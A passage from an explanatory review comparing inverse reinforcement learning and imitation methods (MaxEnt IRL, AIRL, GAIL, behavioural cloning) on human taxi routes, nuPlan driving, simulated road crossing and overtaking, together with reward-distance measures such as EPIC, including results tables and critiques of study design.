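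AIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other neural methods. With only 100 training trips, it beat the older models in a test on destinations absent from the training data. Behavioural cloning did poorly with 100 or 1,000 trips but came close to AIRL with 10,000. AIRL's advantage over cloning may therefore be small when data is plentiful.

AIRL also took much longer to train than the recursive logit. With 10,000 trips, it took about five hours, plus another hour to compute the features of the remaining trip, while the recursive logit took four minutes. Once trained, both could predict all the test routes within about four seconds.

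Individual differences mattered here too. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, Zhao and Liang gave the model a set of learned numbers describing each driver. This raised the average log-probability of the real routes from −4.21 to −3.87, making a typical real route about 40% more likely under the model.

### Driving in traffic

A driver in traffic has too many possible paths for an exact backward pass, so MaxEnt IRL studies of driving have to approximate the partition function. *HAD-Gen* (2025) does this with a limited number of generated trajectories that start from the same situation as the recorded one. The reward weights then depend on which alternatives the researcher generates. For example, if neither the recorded trajectory nor any generated one includes hard braking, the fit contains no evidence about how much drivers dislike it.

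Adversarial methods run a policy to generate the trajectories they compare with the demonstrations. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the first use of GAIL on NGSIM, a dataset of recorded American road traffic. GAIL produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than behavioural cloning, especially over long rollouts, where cloning's errors compound.

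*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) trains AIRL on recorded traffic to predict the behaviour of human drivers, and adds a constant to the reward at each step. A positive constant counteracts AIRL's tendency to end episodes early.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *DriveMLP*. They trained the same neural network in four ways and tested each version on nuPlan, a benchmark built from over 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. The methods were AIRL, behavioural cloning, BC-RL (cloning combined with a safety reward) and their own method, expert-guided reinforcement learning (EGRL).

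EGRL rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded car's position and speed. The position part of the reward is

exp(−α × distance from the recorded position / distance the recorded car moved in that step)

so it tolerates larger errors at higher speeds. An episode ends with a penalty if the policy leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recording. Unlike AIRL's reward, this one never changes during training.

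The table shows nuPlan's overall score, where higher is better. In the replay tests, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive tests, simple rules make them respond to the policy.

| Method | Standard set, replay | Standard set, reactive | Hard set, replay | Hard set, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 | 17.06 | 19.50 |
| AIRL | 51.74 | 58.74 | 43.00 | 52.09 |
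| BC-RL | 77.19 | 78.05 | 66.05 | 65.35 |
| EGRL | 90.38 | 86.51 | 76.68 | 74.50 |

AIRL beat cloning in three of these four tests but fell far behind the other two methods. Canevaro and colleagues found it the hardest method to scale because it was unstable, even after they added a gradient penalty and softened the discriminator's labels. On a small simulated motorway, it scored about as well as BC-RL and slightly below EGRL, but took three times as many training steps as EGRL.

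AIRL also scored higher when the other cars could react, possibly because replayed cars don't brake for the policy, as in the earlier merging example.

These scores rate driving quality, including safety and progress, so they only indirectly measure how human the driving is. They also don't measure whether AIRL inferred the drivers' preferences, which EGRL doesn't try to do. EGRL's reward measures closeness to one recording, so it doesn't indicate what the driver would want on a different road. Canevaro and colleagues designed EGRL and may have tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with.

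### Crossing the road and overtaking

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. They argue that standard AIRL assumes people plan further ahead than they do. Their version, SC-AIRL, trains several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate network, the *router*, sets each policy's weight in each state.

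The models were tested on road layouts and traffic scenarios left out of training. On the crossing task, the model's most probable action matched the participant's 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL. On the overtaking task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

These are large gains, but limited foresight may not explain all of them. Kim and colleagues fit the router directly to the participants' actions after adversarial training. Standard AIRL gets no such step, and fitting a policy directly to recorded actions is a good way to improve this score. The same people appear in both the training and test data, so the test doesn't show how well either model predicts a new person.

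Planning depth is also hard to interpret. Each policy sums a limited number of rewards but still uses a learned estimate of everything that follows. A short depth therefore means that training relied more on this estimate, which isn't quite the same as a person ignoring the distant future. However, Kim and colleagues report that measures based on the inferred depth correlate with participants' anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that these measures capture some real differences between people.

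SC-AIRL learned a reward consistent with standard AIRL's. Its ten-point gain in prediction accuracy therefore came mainly from its model of how people plan, and is not evidence of a more accurate reward.

Real shared spaces are harder to study because people respond to each other. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Alsaleh and Sayed as one that used learned reward weights to interpret interactions in mixed traffic. Alsaleh and Sayed later applied multi-agent AIRL to cyclists and pedestrians. Multi-agent AIRL relies on the equilibrium assumption from the narrow-bridge example.

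### Tests with a known reward

To test reward recovery, researchers use simulated demonstrators whose reward they chose themselves.

In 2020, Freire and colleagues introduced *DERAIL*, a set of small tasks that each test one ability of an imitation or reward-learning algorithm. One task offers a safe path and a risky shortcut, which tests for the error that biased MaxEnt IRL towards risky actions. Another can end early, which exposes methods whose rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative. These tasks are too simple to predict performance in traffic, but they make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Freire and colleagues found that results depended heavily on implementation details, and Orsini and colleagues later found the same on a much larger scale.

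Most of these tests, like the 2017 imitation benchmarks, score the behaviour an algorithm produces. Comparing the rewards themselves requires a distance measure that ignores shaping and scale. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposes one, called EPIC.

EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s) and M by γΦ̄ − Φ̄, where Φ̄ is the average of Φ. All the Φ terms cancel in the formula, so C stays the same.

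EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the standard forms of the two rewards. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC can detect reward errors that a behavioural score misses, as in the building with two doors. Unrestricted AIRL's reward for the doors reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but its EPIC distance from the true reward is about 0.58 if every combination of state, action and next state counts equally and there is no discounting. The distance is large because EPIC also compares the two rewards for the case where the left door leads to the other room. A state-only reward that is correct up to a constant has a distance of zero.

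Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how badly a policy trained on the learned reward can do, even under different dynamics. This makes EPIC a better guide to transfer than the policy's score in the original environment. However, EPIC ignores any constant added to every reward, and such a constant can change behaviour if episodes vary in length.

The reward distance EPIC requires reward values for transitions that may never occur, such as a door leading to the wrong room, and a learned reward can be arbitrary for those transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines reward distances when the data cover few of the possible transitions. Its experiments include rewards learned from five trajectories per run with MaxEnt IRL, AIRL and a third method. It studies how to compare rewards, so it isn't designed to rank the methods used to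 learn them.

On human data, a reward distance could still measure whether MaxEnt and AIRL infer similar rewards from the same people. A large disagreement would show that at least one of the inferred rewards is wrong. Both could be wrong even if they agree, since both methods assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. None of the human studies above reports such a comparison.

### Few direct comparisons

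Comparisons of MaxEnt IRL and AIRL on the same human data are rare. None of the studies described here uses the same features, the same type of reward model and similar tuning for both methods, though the Shanghai study comes closest. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025) uses demonstrations from bees rather than humans, but it lists MCE IRL, AIRL, GAIL and behavioural cloning among its comparison methods.

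There is even less evidence about how people behave when conditions change. The 2017 maze and ant experiments tested transfer with simulated demonstrators. Zhao and Liang tested new destinations, but on the same streets and in the same six days of data. They also removed a road from the map and showed how AIRL's predicted routes changed, but had no data on how real drivers responded to that road being closed.

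Barnes and colleagues found that a reward model trained in one region did worse in others, which they attribute to local preferences. Errors in local map data could also contribute.

The table summarises the main human studies. None of them measures how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

| Study | MaxEnt IRL | AIRL | GAIL | Cloning | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | Yes | No | No | No | Routes on new trips |
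| Google Maps | Yes | No | No | No | Routes on new trips, and in other regions |
| Shanghai taxis | Recursive logit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routes on new trips, including new destinations |
| nuPlan driving logs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Quality of simulated driving |
| Road crossing and overtaking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Actions on new layouts and in new traffic |
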